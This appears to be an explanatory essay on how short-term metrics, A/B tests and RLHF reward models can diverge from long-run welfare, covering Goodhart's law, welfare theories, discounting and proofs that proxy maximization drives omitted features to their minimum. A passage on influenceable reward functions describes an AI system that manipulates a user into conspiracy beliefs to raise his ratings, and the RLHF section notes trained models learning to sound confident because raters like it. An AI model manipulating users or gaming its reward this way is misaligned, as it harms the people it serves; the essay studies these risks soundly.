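# Short-term metrics and long-run welfare in AI development

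## Metrics, targets and the long run

Companies that build AI systems improve them largely by raising metrics they can measure within days or weeks, such as user ratings, time spent, revenue and scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). The effects that matter most can take far longer to appear. A student who works with an AI tutor for a term may find out only years later whether she can reason without it, and the effects of a change in how a society gets its news may take a generation to show. Short-term metrics and long-run welfare often improve together, but in some cases raising a metric reduces welfare.

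A diet can illustrate most of the terms in this section. Suppose a man who wants to be healthy weighs himself every morning. His weight is a *metric*, a quantity that someone measures and uses to judge how things are going. It is also a *proxy*, because he uses it to stand in for his health, which is harder to measure. Once he resolves to lose five kilos, weight becomes a *target*, a metric that a person, or in AI a training process, is trying to move. If he judges the diet after two weeks, two weeks is his *horizon*, the span of time over which he counts outcomes. *Optimization pressure* is how hard he searches for ways to hit the target. With light pressure, he skips dessert, and both his weight and his health improve. If he pushes much harder, he may sweat out water before weighing himself or take up smoking to dull his appetite, which lowers his weight but harms his health. His underlying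 goal is *long-run welfare*, meaning how well a life goes over the whole period that an action affects. With AI systems, the lives in question may be those of the user, other people in society, or future generations.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists met the problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation adopted intermediate targets for the quantity of money. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country chose the measure that had tracked national income, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, told a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law*, an encyclopedia entry on his own idea, Goodhart (2015) recalls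 that in most countries the breakdown was worst for the measure the central bank had chosen.

Goodhart meant his law as a joke. By his own account it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis, so it deserves a little suspicion. Selection could explain part of the effect, because the measure with the best past record has probably had some luck and will look worse afterwards even if nobody targets it. But selection alone would only bring the chosen measure back to the level of the others, and Goodhart observed that chosen measures did worse than the others. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* (1986), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, offers some independent support. It describes a comparison of developed economies by Andersen, who found that in each country the targeted measure related to the economy differently from the untargeted ones. The usual explanation is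 that people change their behaviour once a measure is targeted. Goodhart adds that the authorities have their own reasons to want a success, and may ignore manipulation of the figure when they notice it.

Most people know Goodhart's law in a shorter form. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it the wording now in common use, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The popular version is broader than the original, since it covers any measure. It is also stronger, since it omits Goodhart's "will tend to", which left open the possibility that a measure might still work after becoming a target.

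Campbell's law, which the American social scientist Donald Campbell formulated at about the same time, states that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on children's gains in test scores taught the answers to items on the final test. The scores no longer measured learning, as Goodhart's law predicts, and the teaching also got worse, which is the further damage Campbell's law describes.

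### How a metric steers an AI system

Metrics enter AI development by two main routes, one through the product and one through the model itself.

The first is the A/B test, a randomized experiment on users. A company that wants to try a new layout for its assistant's answers, for example, randomly splits a sample of users into two groups, shows one the old layout and the other the new one, and after a week or two compares them on a metric picked in advance. Suppose that 4.0% of 100,000 users click a link under the old layout and 4.2% of another 100,000 do under the new one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in forty, so the team concludes that the change caused most of it, ships the new layout to everyone, and tests the next idea. After hundreds of rounds, the product has changed a great deal in ways that raise the metric, though perhaps nobody ever decided that it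 should change in those ways. The test measures only effects that appear while it runs, so a change that pleases users in the first week but drives them away in the sixth month will pass.

The second route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models, and it goes in three steps.

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and people mark which they prefer.
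2. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. It assigns each answer a score *r*, and in the standard set-up the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean even odds; a lead of one point means that about 73% of raters should choose A, and a lead of two points about 88%.
3. Developers adjust the first model, over very many attempts, so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

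By the end of step 3, the model has learned to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is twice removed from anyone's long-run welfare, because it predicts raters' judgements, and those judgements are guesses about whether an answer is good, usually made within minutes of reading it. If the raters happen to like confident answers, the reward model will score confidence highly, and the trained model will sound confident.

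Developers have good reasons to use short-term metrics. No one could have told by looking at the two layouts that one would draw an extra 0.2 percentage points of clicks, and without a number the team would have argued about taste. A two-week test allows about 25 rounds of correction a year, while a five-year study of the same users allows one round in five years. Outsiders can also hold a company to a published figure. A reward model can score every one of a hundred million conversations, which is more than any staff could read. *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023), a guide to designing measurement systems, describes the ideal metric as one that gives free, understandable, fair, incorruptible and immediate insight, and warns that such properties conflict with one another. A team that gave up every short-term metric would lose most of its ability to notice and fix mistakes, including mistakes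 that hurt users.

### The claim that reliance on metrics is a fundamental problem

*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020), a review of case studies revised for the journal *Patterns* in 2022, gives the broadest statement of the worry for AI. Training a neural network means adjusting its internal parameters to reduce a cost function, a single number for how badly the network performs. In deep learning, then, a measure is the target by definition, and Goodhart's law is about measures that become targets. Because AI is also very effective at optimizing whatever metric it is given, Thomas and Uminsky infer that it heightens every risk that metrics already carried.

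The inference also assumes that the measure and the goal differ. They barely differ for a chess program trained to win games, so optimizing the measure as hard as possible is not a problem. Thomas and Uminsky claim that any metric is only a proxy for what people care about, and this is true of most of what AI companies measure. In 2012, YouTube announced that it took longer viewing as a sign of happier viewers. Guillaume Chaslot, a former engineer there, says this choice favoured conspiracy videos because viewers who have come to distrust all other media keep watching. This is one insider's account rather than a measurement, but time spent and satisfaction clearly differ even without it.

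Their other cases show how ordinary the failures are. When England's health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free up staff, and some kept patients queuing in ambulances. Official figures had 90% of patients seen within four hours, but in a survey of patients the figure was 69%. Essay-grading software used in at least 22 American states scores features such as sentence length and vocabulary, and computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words scores well. Thomas and Uminsky also cite a classification of four ways in which a proxy can fail. Their review covers only failures, so it shows that metric-driven systems go wrong in many fields but not how often they do.

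Organisations tend to favour short-term effects because these are much easier to measure, even when no one has judged that later effects matter less. Click-through rates, monthly customer losses and quarterly earnings are available on a regular schedule. Long-term trends have many causes, so even a company that waited five years would struggle to tell which of its thousands of changes had produced the result. When someone opens a long investigative article, for example, the click is recorded immediately, but the article's effect on the reader's understanding of a complex issue, or on a law that changes as a result, is not.

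Their main business case is Wells Fargo, an American bank. It wanted lasting relationships with its customers and measured them by cross-selling, roughly the number of the bank's products that each customer household holds. This was sensible, since a family with its mortgage, savings and credit card at one bank is unlikely to leave. But according to a U.S. Department of Justice document, Wells Fargo presented the metric's growth to investors as proof that its strategy was working. The document also says that this growth affected the pay of certain executives, and that one of them ran a sales model based on volume while the bank told the public that it sold according to need.

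Wells Fargo employees under pressure opened accounts that customers had never agreed to. Thomas and Uminsky put the number at 3.5 million, following an article by Harris and Tayler in the *Harvard Business Review*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* (2020) refers only to thousands of employees and "millions of accounts or products". The bank's $3 billion payment included $500 million for misleading investors between 2012 and 2016. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, said that "unused, unneeded or unauthorized" accounts had inflated the metric (quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Wells Fargo to Pay $3B to DOJ, SEC Over Fake Accounts*, 2020).

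Thomas and Uminsky propose keeping metrics but using several at once, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving a range of stakeholders, including the people a system affects most. Wells Fargo began using several metrics at once after its scandal, according to NC State University's *Preventing Metrics from Replacing Your Strategy*. Defenders of measurement accept much of the critics' diagnosis. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don’t Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*, a reply to Harris and Tayler, quotes the historian Jerry Muller, a well-known critic of performance measurement, as saying that the problem is "not metrics, but metric fixation". Hardly anyone in the dispute argues for abandoning metrics, and the disagreement is mostly about how much to rely on them and how to design them.

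### Too early, or wrong at any date

People who complain about short-term metrics often don't distinguish between measuring the right quantity too early and measuring the wrong quantity, which waiting would not fix.

A metric can mislead because it is read too early or because it leaves something out. A dieter can make either mistake. If he sweats out two litres of water, his weight drops that day but returns by the end of the week. If he takes up smoking, he may weigh less for years, and the scale will show an improvement throughout because weight doesn't measure the health of his lungs. We can tell the two faults apart by measuring the same quantity at later dates. If the error shrinks, the horizon was too short, but if it persists, the metric leaves something out.

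A tutoring product can have the first fault with almost none of the second. Its developers might measure exactly what they care about, how well pupils solve problems without help, but test them on the afternoon of the lesson, before they have had time to forget. Thomas and Uminsky give a medical example of the second fault. Researchers looked for the factors in patients' records that best predicted a later stroke, and found accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies among them. None of these makes sense as a risk factor for stroke. The data recorded billing codes for stroke, which patients get only if they see a doctor and have the tests, so the model had largely learned to identify people who use health care a lot. Another ten years of the same records would not have corrected this.

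Clicks can both come too early and measure the wrong thing. *Social Data*, a survey of research methods for online data, gives the click-through rate on a results page as a typical measure of how well a search engine works, and cautions that two metrics meant to capture the same thing, such as user satisfaction, may disagree. Users click on a result before they have read the page. The click-through rate also counts a click on a misleading headline the same as a click on a useful page, and collecting more months of clicks would not change that.

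Wells Fargo's main error was to count accounts without asking whether customers wanted or used them. Thomas and Uminsky treat the case as a story about short-term thinking, and they fairly contrast a sales count with a relationship of many years, but tracking the same count for longer would have done little to expose the error. According to the Justice Department, executives focused on keeping this cross-selling metric growing from at least 2007 through 2016, and it did not level off until the second quarter of 2014. Someone who followed it from 2007 to 2014 would have thought the bank was succeeding.

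The two faults need different fixes. A developer can address early reading by waiting, or by finding early signs that predict the later value well. Fixing a wrong measure requires measuring something else or adding what is missing, some of which may be impossible to measure. A company that extends its tests from two weeks to a year has dealt with the first fault but may still have the second.

Raising a short-term metric often does not conflict with long-run welfare. Anyone who wants to keep the gains from optimization still needs to know when it does, and whether a better-designed metric can remove the conflict or only reduce it.

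## What counts as long-run welfare

Claiming that a metric harms someone's long-run welfare means comparing her life with the one she would have had if the company had built its product differently. This comparison requires a standard for judging which life is better. Philosophers have proposed four main standards, which lead to the same conclusion in many cases but to different conclusions in some that matter a great deal for software.

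### Four accounts of a good life

*Hedonists* judge a life by its balance of pleasure over pain. They count the whole lifetime, so a hedonist can say that a pleasant evening was bad for someone if it led to a decade of misery. *Desire theorists* hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, whether or not it feels pleasant. But people want some things only because they are tired or misinformed, so a third group counts only the preferences a person would hold *on reflection*, given the facts and time to think. *Objective list theorists* hold that certain goods, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, improve a life even if the person doesn't want them. Aristotle's view that a good life consists in flourishing through virtuous action is an objective list theory.

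*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' long-term well-being, describes an athlete who pushes through pain in the gym and is proud of her personal record. Her training can count as good for her on all four accounts. A hedonist subtracts the pain, adds the pride and the later health, and probably gets a positive total. But suppose she trains for ten years, wins nothing, ruins a knee and insists that she would do it again. If the pain outweighs the pleasure, the hedonist has to conclude that she would have been better off not training. A desire theorist doesn't have to conclude this, and neither does someone who counts achievement as good in itself.

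Anderson and colleagues also mention a smoker who enjoys smoking but feels disdain for the habit and worries about his health. His case is difficult for a simple desire theory because he wants the cigarette and also wants to stop wanting it, and the first desire is sometimes stronger. It is easy to resolve on the reflective account because he has already thought about the habit and is against it.

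The hardest case is a user who spends an evening scrolling through a feed and says afterwards that it was time well spent. A hedonist should believe her unless the evening displaced something more enjoyable or made later evenings worse. On the reflective account, she is right if she knows what else she could have done and would still say so. An outsider can overrule her completely only on the objective-list account, on the grounds that she learned nothing and saw no one.

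The objective list has problems, but so does defining welfare as pleasure alone. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, and he expected most of us to refuse a lifetime in it. An AI companion that kept someone happy for decades with invented affection would raise the same doubt about whether pleasure is enough.

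Many complaints about metrics don't depend on which theory of welfare is right. For example, Wells Fargo customers gained nothing under any theory from accounts opened without their agreement. Complaints about time spent on a feed often do depend on the theory, so anyone who makes one should say which theory they are using.

In practice, researchers tend to combine these accounts. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) divides well-being into cognitive capacity, social health, emotional life, and identity and agency, and compares the immediate value of AI with its possible long-run harms in each. For example, a companion chatbot may relieve loneliness now but weaken social skills later. A mixed list is a sensible guide to what to measure. But researchers haven't agreed how much each part should count, so they can't use the list to judge overall welfare when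 the parts conflict, as they would for a user who became happier but less able to get on with people.

### A user with two minds

Companies learn what users want mainly by watching what users do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. The paper's mathematical model assumes that the platform wants its users to be happy, so any harm comes from misreading them rather than from greed.

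The user in the model has an impulsive part, "system 1", and a reflective part, "system 2". She sees one item after another, such as posts or videos. Four numbers describe her situation:

- *v* is the average value of an item to her reflective part while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could be doing during that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that her reflective part still wants more.
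- *p* is the chance that an item hooks her impulsive part, in which case she goes on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

Her visit has two phases. In the first she is getting what she came for, which takes 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and earns her *v* − *W* on each. In the second her reflective part has finished, but she can't leave until an item fails to hook her. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs her *W*. Altogether:

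- expected items = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- expected net utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the second figure is negative, she foresees this and stays away. Suppose *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, so that she wants ten items, and the platform makes its content steadily more moreish.

| Chance *p* that an item hooks her | Items consumed | Net utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
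| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Engagement rises by half while her benefit falls to nothing, and then she quits. A platform that tracked only session length would see steady improvement followed by a sudden, unexplained departure. It could not use session length to distinguish this growth from the growth it would get by leaving *p* at zero and raising *q* to about 0.93, which makes the content interesting for longer. Her sessions would then grow from 10 items to 14, and her net utility would be 7 instead of 1.

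Reducing moreishness to zero isn't always right either, because content that is harder to stop consuming may also be better. If each item's value is 1.5 + 0.4*p*, where *p* is moreishness, a user's utility peaks at *p* = 0.5. She then consumes 11 items and gains 6, compared with 5 when *p* = 0. Engagement peaks when *p* is close to 0.9, where she consumes between 18 and 19 items and gains nothing.

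Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most useful content for only two reasons. The engaging content may be more moreish, or it may hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos in place of one short video that would be enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing utility.

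A platform can learn more by asking users how long they wanted to stay and comparing that with how long they stayed, since the gap in the model is exactly *p*/(1 − *p*). It can also check whether sessions lengthen while fewer people visit, or insert a suggested break. Users who are still interested will carry on after the break, while those who were merely hooked get a chance to leave, so many departures after breaks suggest moreish content. Minimizing regretted time would be a poor target, though, because a user who never visits has none. All these inferences also rely on the designer's assumptions about how features such as breaks and autoplay affect people, which behavioural data alone cannot confirm.

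The model is theoretical and includes no data from real users. It also assumes that the user predicts her own behaviour accurately. A person who always wrongly expected to stop after ten items would keep coming back even though it left her worse off, so even her return would be weak evidence that she benefits. Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than show, that the reflective part's preferences are the user's actual ones, which is plausible for the smoker. They also treat those preferences as fixed, although real preferences change.

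### Why asking people later doesn't settle it

One difficulty with asking users a year later whether a product was good for them is that people adapt. Anderson and colleagues cite psychological evidence that short-term gains in well-being may fade as people get used to them. Adaptation can also hide losses. A man who has gradually replaced his friends with a chatbot may rate his life 7 out of 10, as he did before, because he has stopped expecting company.

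Metrics can also change what people value. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher Nguyen (2024) describes how two of a relative's friends wore Fitbits to count their steps on a holiday in Europe. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goal. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. He calls this *value capture*. It occurs when a person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming, she encounters a simplified version of them in her surroundings, typically a number, and that version, unmodified, comes to dominate her reasoning in that part of life.

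People can use a proxy without value capture. If someone counts her steps for three months, then asks whether her body feels better and stops counting if it doesn't, she still controls how she uses the metric. But capture can happen without a person noticing. An academic may sincerely say he cares about truth while judging each of his papers by its citations.

Nguyen's main evidence is a study of American law school rankings by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Applicants used to compare schools with different missions, some devoted to research and others to serving local communities, and this made them think about what they wanted. Once a magazine published a single ranking, most of them aimed for the highest-ranked school that would admit them. Employers look at rankings too, so some of these students were being practical. But Espeland and Sauder report that a majority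 seemed to care about the rankings themselves.

People who buy Fitbits often want the extra motivation, and Nguyen accepts that the trade can be worth making. But he argues that there is still a drawback even when they consent, because the value fits them badly. People find out what suits them by trying a goal and noticing whether they feel absorbed or bored. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried harder and harder climbs, as most beginners do, and was miserable until he began looking for elegant ones instead. Institutions design metrics to count the same thing everywhere, which leaves no room for this adjustment. In an interview about his book *The Score*, quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he says that "the simplified version takes over". Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, agrees that proxies distort values but replies that they also help people decide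 when their true values are too complicated to measure, so it remains open whether proxies do harm overall.

Surveys may not detect value capture, because a captured user will probably report success. If she has come to value steps, she will look at her step count and say that the device has been good for her.

An AI system that adapts to its user can have a stronger effect, because training may favour changing the user. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The system can show him such material or leave him alone. The first time it shows him some, he rates this at −100. By the second time his views have changed, and he rates it at +100 then and every time after. The total is zero after two steps and 100 after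 three. A system trained to maximize the sum of Bob's ratings, each based on his views at the time, will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

This limits how much a longer horizon can help. A longer horizon exposes some harms, such as the lost trust that follows clickbait, but it also gives a system more time to benefit from influencing people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and a change from one to the other can't be reversed. They prove that if the changed person gives higher average ratings than the unchanged person ever would, changing the person is always optimal over a long enough horizon.

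They then compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation should count.

| Whose evaluation counts | Main fault |
|---|---|
| The person as he is at each moment | Favours turning him into someone easier to please |
| The person as he is at the end | Favours any change he later approves of, including manipulation |
| The person as he is at the start | Holds him to old preferences and can still make him miserable |
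| The person he would have become without the system | Gives up on helping him to improve on that path |
| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Often allows only doing nothing |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Still permits clickbait, and makes for a less capable system |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every person he could become, none of whom may do worse than if the system did nothing | Often allows only doing nothing |

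The third rule, that an assistant should serve a person's original wishes, looks like the safest, but an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how it can go wrong. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant encourages him until he becomes one. He hates the life, but the assistant keeps him at it because that was his original wish. The last rule avoids harm to any of his possible selves, but it would probably also prevent much teaching and therapy, which are meant to change people.

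These toy examples use invented numbers, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also note that if Bob had instead been led to something he would be glad to have discovered, the influence would seem welcome, even though the numbers could be the same. We can't tell from ratings, however late they are collected, whether a change in someone's preferences is legitimate, because that is a moral question.

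### The paternalism objection

A critic can start from the woman who enjoyed her evening on the feed. She is an adult who has thought about it and says the time was well spent. The company doesn't know that she spent the day looking after a dying parent, or that her other options for the evening were worse. Philosophers have argued about the good life for more than two thousand years without agreeing, and the company would be choosing one answer for hundreds of millions of people of different religions and cultures. Appealing to what she would want on reflection makes the problem worse, because nobody can observe her ideal preferences and anyone can substitute their own. The company also has money at stake in the answer. Even if she is mistaken, people are entitled to make some mistakes with their own time.

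Anderson and colleagues accept that the concern is real. They propose an optional mode, offered alongside the ordinary assistant, with openly stated objectives. When the assistant disagrees with a user, it should briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user should be able to override it or switch the mode off. The smoker could then ask for help, and the woman with the feed could be left alone. Anderson and colleagues admit that an opt-in design still involves some paternalism, since defaults, labels and the framing of the choice steer people, and they want those design choices audited too.

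A product designed for engagement also has defaults. A feed that ranks by clicks and autoplays the next video favours the user's impulses over her plans, so leaving it unchanged is not neutral. Some steering is therefore unavoidable, but a company would still have to justify the direction it chose.

The right to override also doesn't settle which preferences an assistant should follow when a person's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. Obeying would deny her the help she first asked for, while refusing would take away her right to override. A waiting period might help, since a change of mind that lasts until the morning is more likely to be considered, but it would still give her earlier preferences some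 authority over her later ones. Choice works best as a safeguard when a person's preferences are fairly stable, and the people most changed by a product may be the least likely to switch on a mode that restrains it.

### How much a later harm should count

Even people who agree on a standard of welfare have to decide how much a harm in 30 years matters compared with a benefit today. Economists do this with a *discount rate*, a yearly percentage that reduces the weight of later outcomes. At a rate *r*, a harm of size *H* that arrives in *t* years has a present weight of *H*/(1 + *r*)^*t*. A harm of size 100 that arrives in 30 years has a present weight of 74 at a rate of 1%, 41 at 3% and 23 at 5%. A company using the 5% rate would therefore accept that harm in exchange for any present benefit above 23.

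A two-week A/B test discounts the future more heavily than any of these rates, since it gives no weight to anything after day 14. Even at 10% a year, the harm in 30 years would keep about 6% of its weight. A company can defend the short test by saying it can't measure later effects, but discounting doesn't justify ignoring them.

Some reasons for discounting are uncontroversial. If the harm is a loss of about £100 in 30 years, £41 invested now at 3% will grow enough to cover it. A distant harm may also never happen, which is another reason to give it less weight. Economists often write the discount rate as *r* = δ + η*g*, where *g* is the growth rate of incomes and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With 2% growth and η equal to 1, η*g* is 2%. The remaining term, δ, is *pure time preference*, which reduces the weight of an outcome simply because it comes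 later.

The growth term in a discount rate converts money into welfare, so it shouldn't be applied to harm already measured as welfare. If a 3% rate consists of 2% for growth and 1% for pure time preference, a loss of money worth 100 in 30 years counts as 41 today, but suffering of size 100 should count as 74. Applying the full rate would nearly halve that weight on the assumption that the sufferers will be richer, even though being richer doesn't make suffering of a given size any less bad.

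Within one life, pure time preference is at least partly a person's own business. A woman of 30 who smokes and falls ill at 60 gets both the pleasure and the illness. Some philosophers think her impatience is irrational, because the later pain will be just as much hers, but she isn't imposing it on anyone else. Inconsistent impatience raises a different problem. Many people would take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, yet prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30. No constant discount rate produces both choices, and after 30 days they will want to switch to the £100. Kleinberg and colleagues model this conflict between impulse and plan. A metric that records only choices made on the spot will always favour the impulse over the plan.

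None of this justifies discounting other people's welfare. If a product benefits today's users and harms their children, the children bear the harm of their parents' impatience. Defenders of some discounting point out that future people may never exist, and that counting them fully could require enormous sacrifices from everyone alive now. The first point justifies a discount rate equal to the chance of catastrophe, but that adjusts for risk, not time. The second is a reason to limit what morality can demand of us, which doesn't require treating a later person's pain as less important. With pure time preference at 3% a year, preventing one death today would take priority over preventing two deaths in 30 years, and some of the people who would die then cannot object because they have not been born yet.

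## Why maximizing a partial measure sacrifices what it leaves out

Suppose a company had settled all of these questions, and knew exactly what made its users' lives go well and how much weight to give each later year. It could still measure only part of what mattered. The philosopher Neth sets out the case against maximizing that part as an argument with two premises:

1. Maximizing the proxy drives every omitted feature to its minimum.
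2. It is bad for every omitted feature to be at its minimum.
3. Therefore, maximizing the proxy is bad.

An *omitted feature* matters to the goal but is not part of the proxy. The first premise has a short proof, given some assumptions about costs, but the second is harder to defend.

### The first premise

The proof uses a model of a world with limited resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, build it from five parts:

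- *Features* are the aspects of the world that someone cares about. Each is a number, and more is better.
- Each feature has a *lower bound*, the least it can be.
- A *cost constraint* limits which combinations are affordable. Raising any feature adds to the cost, so at some point having more of one means having less of another.
- *True utility* depends on all the features and rises with each of them.
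- *Proxy utility* depends on only some of the features, and rises with each of those.

An optimizer, which could be a training process or a company running A/B tests, moves the world from one feasible state to another until proxy utility is as high as possible. The model does not otherwise restrict the path.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that ranks content for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, true utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly. It ends below its starting level whichever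 two features the designers choose. If the proxy is a simple sum and no feature can go below zero, revenue and engagement quality finish at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. Setting all four to 5 would have given 20.

To see why the omitted features fall to their lower bounds, suppose the optimizer has maximized the proxy score while diversity, one of those features, is still above its lower bound.

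1. Lower diversity slightly. The proxy score stays the same, because diversity isn't part of it.
2. The new state costs less, because every feature costs something.
3. Spend the saving on a little more revenue. Cost has no sudden jumps, so some small increase will be affordable.
4. The proxy score is now higher than before, which contradicts the supposition that it was already the highest possible.

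The same reasoning applies to every omitted feature, so all of them must be at their lower bounds when the proxy is at its maximum.

The proof applies even if the measured features have no value in themselves, so, as Neth points out, it also covers a proxy that was only correlated with the goal in the past. A click is not in itself good for anyone, so a company that maximizes clicks may be leaving out everything that matters to the user. The proof does require the features to compete for the same resources. If diverse content itself brought in revenue, cutting diversity would not let the optimizer gain more revenue, and the proof would not apply.

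### A worked example

Neth illustrates the model with two features, *x* and *y*, which could be happiness and beauty. True utility is *x* + *y*, but only *x* is easy to measure, so the proxy is *x*. Neither feature can go below zero, and 2^*x* + 2^*y* can't exceed 20. Each extra unit of a feature therefore uses up twice as much of that limit as the one before.

Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), with a utility of 6. The cost is 8 + 8 = 16, which leaves some slack. An optimizer that cuts *y* only when it has to can raise *x* to about 3.58 without reducing *y*, which raises utility to 6.58. After that, it can raise *x* only by cutting *y*, and each equal increase in *x* requires a larger cut than the last.

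| *x* (the proxy) | *y* | True utility | Rate at which *y* falls per unit of *x* gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0, while there is slack |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | *y* can't fall further |

The fall in utility after its peak of 6.58 is an example of *proxy failure*, in which raising the proxy further lowers the goal it stands for. The best feasible state has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32 and a utility of 6.64. At the peak, the optimizer was within 0.06 of this maximum without measuring *y*. Most of the loss came at the end, when the optimizer gave up two units of *y* for the last quarter-unit of *x*.

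The starting point also matters. From (2, 2), where utility is 4, the optimizer can raise *x* to 4 before it has to reduce *y*. This increases utility to 6. The optimizer then continues to the same corner as before, where utility is 4.25, slightly higher than at the start.

### Applying the example to time

We can apply Neth's example, which doesn't involve time, to short-term metrics by letting *x* be a user's welfare during a two-week test and *y* the part of her later welfare that the product affects. The test omits *y* because *y* hasn't happened yet. In *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, the neuroscientist Oliver Braganza similarly argues that people have to settle a competition in limited time, so they can't use information that arrives afterwards. For example, a journal would ideally know whether a study will replicate before accepting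 it, but nobody knows this when the editors have to decide.

On this reading, slack consists of improvements that help now without doing harm later. Correcting an AI tutor's wrong answers is probably one of these. Once the developers have made most such improvements, the changes that still raise the metric are more likely to do harm later, such as giving pupils complete solutions so that they finish more exercises today but remember less next year.

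Running more short tests may not expose the loss. If last month's change is doing slow damage, both groups in this month's test are using a product that includes it. The damage affects them equally, so comparing them won't reveal it.

In the model, early and later welfare compete for limited resources, but whether they do in practice will vary by product. A tutor that makes algebra enjoyable this week may also make pupils more willing to study it next year, in which case sacrificing *y* would not increase *x*.

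### When minimizing the omitted features is bad

After proving the first premise, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the resulting state "may not even be suboptimal". Neth gives a case where it is optimal. Suppose *x* + *y* can't exceed 5, neither can go below zero, true utility is *x* + 2*y*, and this time the proxy is *y*. Maximizing the proxy puts all 5 units into *y* and leaves *x* at zero. Utility is then 10, the highest possible, because each unit of *y* uses as much of the limit of 5 as a unit of *x* but adds twice as much utility.

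To rule out such cases, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. Ignoring the lower bounds for now, the states that reach at least a given level of utility with the available resources must form a closed and bounded set, and this must hold for every level. Roughly, anyone who changes the world far enough in any direction must either run out of resources or end up with utility below the given level.

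The first example meets this condition because *x* stays below 4.33 however low *y* goes, so it can't make up for a large fall in *y*. The second example doesn't, since lowering *x* to −100 would free enough resources to raise *y* to 105, for a utility of 110, and one could continue in that direction forever. Compactness usually holds because of diminishing returns, which eventually make further trades in the same direction not worthwhile.

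Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under Compactness, maximizing any proxy that omits a feature can lead to an arbitrarily bad outcome if an omitted feature has a low enough lower bound. They also prove that this guarantee holds only under Compactness. If *y* in the first example could fall to −10 instead of stopping at 0, maximizing *x* would gain only another 0.07 units of *x*, but utility would end at about −5.7.

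Neth has two objections to using Compactness to support the second premise. One is that Compactness doesn't show that any harm will happen. The theorem describes what would follow if the lower bounds were very low, but the real bounds may be higher. The example that starts at (2, 2) satisfies Compactness, yet maximizing the proxy leaves the world slightly better off because *y* can't go below zero.

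Neth's other objection is that Compactness rules out any utility function with a worst possible level. If utility can't fall below −50, then every feasible state has a utility of at least −50, even one with *y* at minus a million, so the set of such states is unbounded in that direction. But a metric can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth shows this by compressing the utilities in his first example into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of the states. Compactness now fails, but the best state still has *x* and *y* at 3.32, and maximizing *x* still leads away from it to the corner.

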